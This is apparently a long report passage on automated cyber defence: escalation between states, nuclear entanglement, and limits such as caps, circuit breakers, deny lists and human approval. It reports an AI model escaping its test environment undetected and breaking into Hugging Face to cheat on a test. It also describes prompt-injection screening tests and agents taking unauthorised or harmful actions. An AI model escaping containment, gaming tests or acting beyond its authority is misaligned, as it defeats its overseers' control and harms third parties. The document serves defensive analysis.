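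The first premise is the easiest to accept, because in 2024 someone forged probes that appeared to come from Tor relays, which led hosting companies to suspend innocent customers. The third is the weakest, because there is little evidence that states have authorised such actions. Finding a way into a foreign server also takes time, so a defence that responds within seconds would need access prepared beforehand or an agent that can break in very quickly.

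Secrecy makes the fourth premise more plausible. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, note that most states classify their cyber operations, so an apparently unprovoked attack may be a proportionate reply to an operation known only to a few cleared officials. If A's software reacted to a false signal, even B's cleared officials would know of nothing that explained the attack.

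Some of the five premises make others more likely. A state that fears fast attacks has more reason to automate its replies, and once it does, its rival has more reason to do the same. If each premise held half the time, all five would therefore probably hold together in more than the one case out of 32 expected if they were independent. A war would also require a sixth step, in which one side moves from cyber operations to armed force.

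How far an automated exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. Healey and Singh borrow the idea of feedback gain from control theory, where it means the ratio of the feedback to whatever prompted it. An exchange dies down if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as with b in the model of cascades. If two governments each set their software to hit back slightly harder than they were hit, as a deterrent, the gain would be above 1.

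Healey and Singh think long delays make escalation more likely, because a state may not recognise an attack as a response to something it did months earlier. By that reasoning, fast automated replies could reduce confusion, but only if the state receiving them really did attack first. If the first signal was false, that state has no earlier action to connect with the reply, however quickly it comes. Diplomats also have no time to intervene if ten replies happen in ten minutes rather than ten months.

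### How a third party could provoke two others

Snowden worried that someone else could control where MonsterMind struck back. In his example, reported in The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014), someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

The simpler way to do this is to forge the source address, as in the Tor attack, but that would fail against a defence that checks for a completed handshake. The other way is to take over a computer in Russia and attack from there. That traffic passes the check because the computer can complete the handshake. If the computer belongs to a hospital, disabling it may interrupt patients' care even though the American software followed its rule correctly.

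The third party only has to cross the threshold that triggers an automated response, as an attacker does when locking other people's accounts. It doesn't have to persuade an intelligence analyst that Russia ordered the attack. It could also attack Russia from a hijacked American computer at the same time, so that each government has an attack to blame on the other.

In practice, an attacker would find it hard to know what to send to trigger retaliation. Anyone can find a login page's lockout limit by entering enough wrong passwords, but an attacker could confirm a secret retaliation rule only by setting it off. Investigators may also find the culprit afterwards. The source of the forged Tor traffic went offline about two and a half weeks after the complaints began. A diplomatic protest could still be corrected after that delay, but an automatic reply would have happened long before.

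A third party could cause the same confusion by accident. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer warns that an AI model told to breach one network might unexpectedly attack another organisation, such as the target's cloud provider. The article describes how, in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment without its handlers' knowledge and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test. If it had broken into a foreign ministry instead, the traces might have led back to an American company, and a defence that judged only the traffic could not have distinguished the intrusion from an attack that someone had ordered.

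### When nuclear and conventional forces share a network

In the most serious version of the argument, cyber operations could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. A state might escalate deliberately, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. It might escalate inadvertently, for example by mistaking a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Or a weapon might be used by accident, through a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism.

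Schneider argues that the risk depends on the shape of the network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. If most information passes through a few large hubs, the network is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can cripple it. A network of many small nodes with several paths between them can keep working after losing some nodes. The risk also depends on whether nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement.

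| | A few large hubs with few paths | Many small nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Certainty can lead to deliberate nuclear use, because an attacker who knows that disabling one hub will blind the other side's nuclear forces has a reason to strike first. If the nuclear network is separate, the attacker can also be surer of what it is hitting. Inadvertent and accidental nuclear use result from uncertainty.

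The main concern with an automated defence that acts abroad is that it could disrupt an entangled hub. State A's software might trace an attack to a data centre in state B and disrupt it, unaware that the centre also processes missile warnings. B's commanders could mistake the loss of those warnings for the start of a nuclear strike. This is possible but unlikely to happen by chance, since Schneider considers nuclear command systems extremely hard to reach by cyberattack.

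Schneider is more concerned about attacks that leave a system running but make people doubt its data. An attacker may not need to change much, because operators who discover some false information and don't understand how the software combines its sources may stop trusting all of it. If their government fears a cyberattack and has therefore put its forces on alert and given local crews more authority, there is little room for error. Schneider doesn't discuss alert floods, but one could have a similar effect by filling a trusted system with false information.

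The theory places the greatest risk of accidents in networks of many small nodes, yet Schneider places the most dangerous attacks on data at large, central nodes. Both claims could be true, because real warning networks combine the two, with many sensors feeding a few processing centres. This combination makes the categories, which Schneider offers as hypotheses, harder to test. In the same article, Schneider doubts that cyber operations will have the catastrophic effects many people fear, and notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

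The Just Security article reaches a similar view of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Such an agent would run a whole campaign of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. According to the article, these agents are unlikely to change states' reasons for avoiding war. But it warns that states would attack military systems more often, using tools whose failures nobody understands well. An operation could spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, and cause a crisis before anyone could explain what had happened.

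The number of operations alone could make a large difference. If one operation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a state that runs 100 a year can expect such a failure once a century. At 10,000 operations a year, it can expect one every year, even if the agents are no more error-prone than people.

### Why cyber attacks have rarely led to war

However, states have a long record of restraint. They have spied on and sabotaged one another through computer networks for decades, and very little of this has led to serious conflict outside those networks. No state treated Russia's NotPetya attack of 2017 as grounds for war, although it did billions of dollars of damage around the world.

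Schneider reviews several kinds of research on cyber operations and escalation: statistical studies of many operations, studies of their use in conventional wars, war games, and survey experiments. None found that cyber operations are associated with more violent crises, and some found that they can calm a crisis. This is stronger evidence than a list of famous cases because the methods agree despite having different weaknesses.

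Researchers give several reasons for the pattern. Cyberattacks seldom do lasting physical damage, and they don't seem to provoke the anger that bombs do. Attackers also depend on some of the same networks as their targets. Healey and Singh add that states have learned roughly how far they can go without drawing serious retaliation, and that leaders under pressure to act can use a cyberattack instead of force.

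Attribution is also more reliable than the example of the Russian hospital implies. Besides tracing the address the traffic came from, investigators compare the attacker's tools and targets with earlier cases, and they can ask who had a reason to attack. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages. A third party that hijacks one Russian computer fakes only a small part of this evidence.

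The damage from cyber operations in war has often been temporary and reversible too, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews three decades of them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked the country's communications and energy networks, and Ukraine recovered quickly. If a mistaken counterattack disables a server for an afternoon, both governments have time to discuss it before anyone suffers permanent harm.

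Maschmeyer argues that cyber conflict between states should become less intense as more defenders adopt AI. On this view, AI helps defenders more than attackers because it is good at detecting intrusions but poor at the creativity and deception that the most ambitious attacks require. The claim about detection is convincing, since Hugging Face used AI agents to catch the intruding model almost at once. But that model had found a previously unknown flaw in the environment that was supposed to contain it, which makes the claim about creativity less convincing.

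### Whether the record covers automated defences

Most of the operations behind this record had people in charge. The Just Security article argues that this partly explains the record, since operators could pause, redirect or abort an attack that was going wrong. Software that retaliates without approval removes that chance. It also removes much of the benefit of good attribution, because informants and intercepted messages can't influence a reply that has already gone out.

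Two nuclear false alarms show why time to question a warning can matter. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes both. In 1983, Soviet systems wrongly indicated an incoming missile attack, and in 1995, Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led automatically to a counterattack, and in both cases people had time to doubt it. These were nuclear warnings under older technology, so they are only loosely comparable to automated cyber defence.

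Other sources of restraint would survive automation, at least partly. Leaders who fear a war can restrict the rule, for instance by allowing only replies that are easy to undo. Healey and Singh warn that an attack meant to show resolve may enrage its target. Software doesn't get angry, so a rule that caps every reply might produce a milder response than a humiliated government would choose. But leaders have to choose the rule before they know the circumstances in which it will be triggered.

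Damage from cyberattacks may also become harder to reverse. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing how fast attackers disable systems with how fast engineers restore them. If attackers disable 12 systems a day and engineers restore 10, then 60 are out of action after a month, even though each can be repaired. With enough automation, they argue, an attacker could keep damage that is reversible in principle from ever being reversed. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, which develops offensive AI agents, so they have some interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. The argument applies to a sustained campaign, not to a single mistaken response.

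Healey and Singh think that even the human record may be a poor guide. They find that cyber conflict has steadily intensified but has not yet spread beyond cyberspace. However, the major cyber powers had other reasons to avoid fighting one another in that period, and generally did so. If great-power crises become more common, the same cyberattacks might have different consequences.

If something has not happened in n comparable cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n, a rule of thumb that gives 95% confidence. Three hundred cyber operations without a war would suggest that fewer than 1% of such operations lead to war. But the cases have to be comparable, and there appears to be no public record of automated retaliation to count. The past is good evidence that governments don't go to war over cyberattacks when they have time to think, but it is weak evidence about automated systems designed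 to act before governments have that time.

### War games and expert exercises

War games can explore situations that haven't occurred. The games in Schneider's review support the case for restraint, with one exception. Players who had a secret way to hack their opponent could become overconfident, which was especially dangerous when the hacking threatened the opponent's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Schneider presents these findings as applying to cyber operations in general, not to defences that retaliate automatically.

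*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a related exercise on AI in war more broadly. It took place at a closed workshop in Washington, part of a study that the Atlantic Council, a think tank, ran with NATO's chief scientist. Policy experts and scholars considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and ranked possible responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict.

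The experts preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Conventional strikes came next, ahead of cyber operations. This order is surprising if cyberattacks are the milder choice, though the experts may have been influenced by what would stop a drone. They considered a nuclear explosion meant to disable the drones' electronics unacceptable.

Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that the use of AI does not by itself determine it. If that also holds for cyber defence, a state would judge an automated counterattack by the damage it did. But Kunertova also found that speed and complexity leave more room for misjudgement. Flooding a commander's software with noisy data could make a situation harder to read, and foreign interference may be difficult to tell from an ordinary fault.

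The workshop collected expert opinion about drones and did not test an automated cyber defence. A closer test could build on the cyber range that Nyberg and colleagues used, with two networks instead of one. Each network would have a defender that could act in the other's network, and a third player would try to provoke both. Researchers could measure how often a false signal led the defenders to act against each other, and how much delaying or capping their responses reduced this. They would still need people to play the two governments, because software can't simulate how frightened leaders would interpret a cyber operation that disabled a hospital.

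## Limiting what an automated defence may do

Caps and delays that might restrain two rival states can also protect a company from its own automated response playbooks. They apply after a program has decided to act. Throttling alerts and improving triage reduce the number of feints that trigger a response, but some will still succeed, so the defence also needs to limit the damage a mistaken response can do.

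### Ten isolations an hour

Suppose an attacker triggers false alerts for 200 office computers at once, and a playbook isolates them all. Analysts take two hours to recognise the flood and reconnect the computers, so the company loses 200 × 2 = 400 machine-hours of work.

With a cap of ten isolations an hour, the defence isolates ten computers immediately and another ten an hour later. By the time the analysts step in, ten computers have been offline for two hours and ten for one hour, a total of 30 machine-hours, which is 370 fewer than without the cap.

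If the alerts are real, the same cap leaves an intruder on 190 connected computers for the first hour and 180 for the second, also a total of 370 machine-hours. If no analyst stepped in, the last ten computers would stay connected for 19 hours. At the average breakout time of 29 minutes reported by CrowdStrike, the intruder would have spread to other computers long before then.

The two figures match because the cap keeps the same computers connected in both cases. If an hour with an intruder on a computer does nine times as much harm as an hour offline, then by the earlier cost formula the cap reduces average harm only when the alerts have less than a 10% chance of being real. A sudden burst of 200 alerts doesn't show that they are false, since fast-spreading ransomware could also cause one.

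Both figures shrink if analysts respond sooner. If they step in after 15 minutes, the cap saves or loses only 47.5 machine-hours. The system should therefore page someone as soon as it reaches the cap.

An attacker can also use up the cap by sending ten feints at the start of each hour, which would leave no isolations for the real intrusion. If the defence chose at random among 200 feints and one real alert, the compromised computer would have about a 5% chance of being among the ten isolated. The defence can do better by first isolating the computers with the strongest evidence of compromise, or by giving each department its own cap.

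### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker suspends all automated response when the response appears to have gone wrong. It might trip after 20 isolations in ten minutes, or when analysts have reversed three of the last ten. Reversals are better evidence of a fault, because a real outbreak could also cause 20 isolations. However, analysts need time to review the isolations before they can reverse any.

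In the example, a breaker that trips after 20 isolations limits the loss from false alerts to 40 machine-hours. If the alerts are real, it leaves 180 compromised computers connected for two hours.

An attacker who knows about the breaker can trip it with 20 feints and then start the real intrusion while automated responses are suspended. Suspending only the playbook that misfired reduces this advantage, because the other playbooks keep running. The company also has to decide who may switch the automation back on, because if the breaker resets itself after a fixed time, the attacker can predict how long the suspension will last.

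People also need to be able to switch an automated defence off themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advised that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. It also warned against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software.

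### Actions that expire or can be undone

An isolation could end after 30 minutes unless an analyst confirms it. If the 200 alerts are false, the company loses 100 machine-hours. If they are real, the compromised computers reconnect and stay exposed for an hour and a half, or 300 machine-hours in total.

Expiry suits blocks on addresses better than the isolation of compromised computers. An address may be forged or may soon belong to someone else, so a permanent block mostly harms innocent people. But malicious software on an isolated computer can resume its activity when the connection returns. Expiry also means that an attacker who wants to keep someone locked out must trigger the lockout repeatedly, though that may take only ten wrong passwords an hour.

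Choosing actions that people can undo also limits the harm. If Microsoft Defender quarantines a suspicious database, the owner can restore it, but a deleted database is lost unless there is a backup.

Badlani and Bansal point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the organisation. Cancelling someone's credentials is easy to undo if software issues new ones automatically, but effectively irreversible if replacing them takes a support ticket and two working days.

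The number of actions matters too, because reconnecting one laptop might take ten minutes, but reconnecting 200 would take more than 33 hours of work. The tools for undoing an action also have to keep working after the defence has acted, which they won't if the defence has blocked the account analysts use to unblock others. These tools need their own credentials, because an intruder who gains access to the tools can reconnect a compromised machine.

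### Machines the defence may not touch

A company may forbid an automated defence to isolate certain machines, such as the payroll server, by having the software check each target against a list before it acts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's national cyber security centre wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends deny lists and limits that agents cannot override. The check should run outside the tool it restrains, because attackers could get round a list kept inside the tool, as they could with DenyHosts.

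However, an intruder on a listed machine is safe from automatic isolation. An attacker who finds the list knows which machines to hide on, much as one who reads the public exclusions in Sigma rules knows which filenames to use. A company can reduce this risk by forbidding only the most disruptive automatic actions on listed machines. For example, the defence might leave the payroll server running but block its new connections to the internet and call an analyst.

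For some equipment, doing nothing is dangerous too. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on AI agents, gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. Regulatory procedures take minutes or longer, so if the substation is on the list, the grid can't respond in time.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

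Suppose a defence restricts a login page when failed logins rise above 100 a minute and lifts the restriction when they fall below 100. If the rate hovers around 100, the restriction keeps switching on and off. Each switch may disturb other tools, as the repeated removal and return of equipment did in the AWS outage.

A lower threshold for stopping, such as 40 a minute, prevents this. The restriction then stays on a little longer than necessary after an attack fades, which usually does little harm. But an attacker can push the rate above 100 once, then keep the restriction in place by holding the rate at 50. If the restriction has a maximum duration, the attacker has to exceed 100 again to renew it.

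A cooldown, a fixed pause before the same rule can act on the same target again, also prevents rapid switching. But if the defence releases a target by mistake, that rule can't act on it again until the pause ends.

### Evidence from a second source

A defence can also require independent evidence before it takes a strong action. Suppose a second source responds instantly and correctly classifies 90% of real alerts and 90% of false ones. It would let through 20 of 200 false alerts, and 40 machine-hours would be lost over two hours. It would miss 20 of 200 real alerts, which would also lose 40 machine-hours.

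| Control | Machine-hours offline if all alerts are false | Machine-hours exposed if all alerts are real |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | 0 |
| Cap of ten isolations an hour | 30 | 370 |
| Circuit breaker after 20 isolations | 40 | 360 |
| Isolation that expires after 30 minutes | 100 | 300 |
| Second source that is 90% accurate | 40 | 40 |

Every row adds up to 400 except the one for the second source, which reduces both kinds of harm by providing better evidence. The other controls reduce one kind of harm but increase the other by the same amount.

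More evidence can also justify stronger action. In the earlier example of 500 alerts, of which 4% were real, an alert that the second source supports has a 27% chance of being real (18 out of 66). That is above the 10% threshold for locking an account but below the 50% threshold for shutting down a login server. If a third source, independent of the others and as accurate as the second, also supported the alert, the chance would rise to 77%.

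The calculation fails if the same feint can fool every source. Two tools that read the same login records will pick up the same failed logins. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But the same cover story may mislead all the agents if they are built on the same model. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three investigations missed more attacks than a single investigation.

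A decoy inside the network is a better second source against an outsider. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC's November 2026 advice includes planting honeytokens, such as fake credentials, where no legitimate user would go. Someone who can only send wrong passwords to a login page can't reach a fake password stored on a server. But an intruder who is already inside could deliberately use it to get that server isolated.

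Waiting for a second source takes time, and an attacker may be able to block that source. If its data stops arriving, the defence should call a person.

### A closed list of commands

Limits on the number and duration of actions don't stop a language model from choosing a harmful command. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a design in which the model can't write commands and can only choose from six actions: block an address, stop a running program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance.

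The model also supplies the target, such as an address or a filename. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format. It inserts the target into a prepared command and checks the completed command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters. The system limits the number of actions in each cycle and applies a cooldown to each combination of rule and target.

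A separate layer screens the model's input and output text. Koutidis and colleagues tested this layer on 1,000 harmless log lines and 200 lines containing planted text. The planted texts came from public collections of prompts used to test whether models misbehave, and 50 of them were disguised, for instance by encoding.

| Screening | Planted texts caught | Median time per request (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
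| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.31 |
| Full screening | 94.5% | 14.14 |
| Simple filter, then full screening | 95.0% | 14.11 |
| Small model first, full screening only if it is suspicious | 58.0% | 0.18 |

No method wrongly flagged more than one of the 1,000 harmless lines. The small model saved time by letting through many of the texts that full screening would have caught. One copy of the full system took 14 seconds per request, so it could screen about 255 requests an hour on the single test computer, and an alert may need several requests. Koutidis and colleagues say the full system is too slow for decisions such as whether to allow a login.

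They also staged three kinds of attack on a working installation. The model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts. All 36 of its responses to password guessing were correct. In response to a stolen account, it four times proposed blocking the attacker's address but never proposed disabling the account. It once proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected that proposal. Every action needed manual approval, and none was carried out.

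The design protects well against a model that writes a destructive command, but much less against one that picks the wrong target, because a hospital's address has the same format as an attacker's. The list also includes deleting files, which may be irreversible. The planted prompts were mostly unlike the false explanations that fooled the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, so the 94.5% is weak evidence about such explanations. AIOpsShield, which hides visitors' text from the agent, addresses them more directly.

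### The dispute over human approval

Manual approval could catch a well-formed command with the wrong target, but it takes time. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites Elastic research in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

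An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine in July 2026 says that people in simulated attacks hesitate under pressure, and attributes this more to a lack of authority than to a lack of information. It argues for systems that decide and act in real time while people set the policy.

Others worry more about the system's mistakes. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack, especially in industrial and medical systems. The experiments by Pasquini and colleagues and by Nyberg and colleagues support this concern, because the agents chose harmful repairs that would go ahead without human approval.

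The two sides are closer than they sound, and in practice they disagree over which actions need human approval. Ferguson supports Britain's proposed Cyber Shield, whose agents would defend systems without necessarily needing human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. John Harmon, an Elastic executive quoted by MeriTalk, says human-speed processes alone can't answer machine-speed intrusions, but he wants people to oversee critical decisions.

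### Which actions need approval

A simple comparison can help to decide. As before, let p be the probability that an alert is real and Cf the cost of a false response. Let q be the share of false responses that a reviewer would catch, t the wait for an answer in hours, and D the harm a real attack does in each hour of waiting. Asking first is better than acting at once when:

q × (1 − p) × Cf > p × D × t

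The left side is the average harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the average harm from the delay. (This ignores the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a response to a real attack.)

Suppose that 20% of alerts are real, the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, and an answer takes 30 minutes. The costs below are invented:

| Action | Cf | D | Harm prevented by asking | Harm from waiting | Better choice |
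|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 10 | 0.72 | 1 | Act at once |
| Cancel credentials, with automatic replacement | 0.5 | 10 | 0.36 | 1 | Act at once |
| Cancel credentials, with replacement in two days | 20 | 10 | 14.4 | 1 | Ask first |
| Isolate a production server | 50 | 40 | 36 | 4 | Ask first |

The two rows for credentials differ only in how hard a mistake is to undo, and that is enough to change the decision. Urgency alone doesn't justify skipping approval. With the server, for example, waiting does four times as much harm as with a laptop, but a mistake does 50 times as much.

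The formula also covers The Cipher Brief's objection to sham review. If the reviewer approves everything, q is zero, and asking for approval only adds delay. The article cites a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" formally carried out changes for engineers in China, often without understanding them. It says an organisation should either slow or narrow the work until review is possible, or admit that the decision is automatic and design the controls accordingly.

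An alert flood makes human approval less useful, because reviewers take longer and catch fewer mistakes. Acting without waiting for approval still isn't safe, because feints make each alert less likely to be real. The defender can protect reviewers' time by requiring approval for only a few kinds of action and by combining similar requests.

With the cap, the defence could isolate the first ten laptops by itself, then ask one person about the remaining 190 as a group. Undoing ten mistaken isolations takes less than two hours of work, while undoing 200 takes more than 33, so it makes sense to require approval based on the total. The reviewer should still look at a few individual cases, because an attacker could hide one real intrusion among 189 feints.

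Organisations can also shorten the wait by agreeing before an attack who may decide. According to MeriTalk, CISA issued an alert on 30 November 2026 telling organisations to name the people authorised to contain attacks. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also reports that the agency urged advance authorisation. An analyst who already has permission to isolate a server can spend the available time on the evidence. But if only one person has that permission, an attacker can wait until that person is asleep or busy.

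### How an agent could earn more authority

Badlani and Bansal recommend starting an agent in shadow mode, where it recommends actions but takes none. The team compares its recommendations with their own decisions. Once the agent is accurate enough on one type of alert, it may act alone on that type only. Badlani and Bansal also advise giving analysts a sample of the routine alerts that the agent handles, so that the analysts keep the skill to check its work.

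This is sensible but requires many cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct recommendations in a row would suggest an error rate below 1%. For a type of alert that appears twice a week, collecting that many would take almost three years. The result would also apply mainly to ordinary alerts. Attackers look for the cases that the agent gets wrong, so the team would need to include feints in the trial to learn how well the agent handles them.

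Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a more formal version, which they call an operational assurance contract. For each level of autonomy, it specifies:

- which tools the agent may use, with separate permissions for reading data, proposing changes and making them
- what evidence the agent must provide, and which independent checks it has to pass
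- how much the agent may spend, and how the organisation will introduce changes gradually, reverse them and keep records

A survey of research on agents that run networks and computer systems finds fairly strong evidence that language models can retrieve information and diagnose faults. The evidence is much less complete for agents that change settings or act without supervision. An organisation that gives an agent more power therefore has less published evidence to rely on, and the agent's mistakes do more damage.

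### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance supports automated response but is cautious about how far it should go. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. It says such platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM or an inexperienced security team. This advice is prudent, but these organisations often have the fewest people to respond by hand.

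The 2026 guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It advises organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval for high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when to require approval. Deleting logs should also require a person's approval, which protects the evidence analysts would need to discover a mistake.

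The guidance recommends that, by default, agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to people. This is a good rule when such cases are rare, but an attacker who can produce hundreds of uncertain alerts can use it to fill the analysts' queue. The guidance also suggests rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, which serve much the same purpose as the budgets for triage agents.

Britain's NCSC has published a framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions and automating the safest first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the safest are often those that advise a person without changing a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says more research is needed on how to prove that an action is low risk. For example, before closing a network connection automatically, a defender might use AI to analyse traffic logs and identify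 every route that customers use.

That kind of proof would help estimate Cf before an attack. But logs show only the routes customers have used, so an annual tax return or an emergency backup might depend on a connection that looked unused for months.

In its November advice, the NCSC says it expects AI agents to become the best defence against automated attacks eventually, but that they will take time to mature. Until then, it prioritises ordinary measures such as removing unnecessary services from the internet. Roth recommends much the same. Removing these services also reduces the number of feints the defence has to handle, because an attacker can't raise false alerts through a login page that isn't reachable from the internet.

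### Exercises with a deliberate flood

The settings for all these limits need testing. The 2025 guidance from ASD's ACSC says that only testing can show whether a SOAR platform responds to alerts as intended. Its list of areas to test includes changes to user directories, theft of stored passwords, and scanning from inside the network, but not alert floods. The guidance does say that the systems that collect and process logs should be free from bottlenecks.

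The 2026 guidance adds chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see how a system copes, and CISA's November alert calls for regular practice of response plans. Neither specifically recommends a deliberate alert flood. There appears to be no published exercise in which testers flooded a working SOC with alerts while its automated responses were switched on.

Such an exercise could use a cyber range and compare three runs: an intrusion alone, a flood alone, and both together. The flood-only run would show how much harm the defence does to its owner. Comparing the two intrusion runs would show how much longer the defence takes to contain the intrusion during a flood. Testers could also record how many times the defence took its default action because nobody answered in time.

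The testers should attack the limits as well. They could use up the cap just before the intrusion, trip the circuit breaker, or start from a machine on the deny list. A defence that survives one pattern of flood may still fail against another, as Shah and colleagues' staffing program did.

On a live network, a company could make the defence record its commands without sending them. This is safer, but it can't reveal a cascade, because nothing gets disconnected and no other program fails as a result. Sending real commands to a small group of spare machines would reveal some of these effects. The exercise should also continue until every isolated machine is back in service, because a company that has reconnected one laptop in ten minutes may never have tried to reconnect 200.
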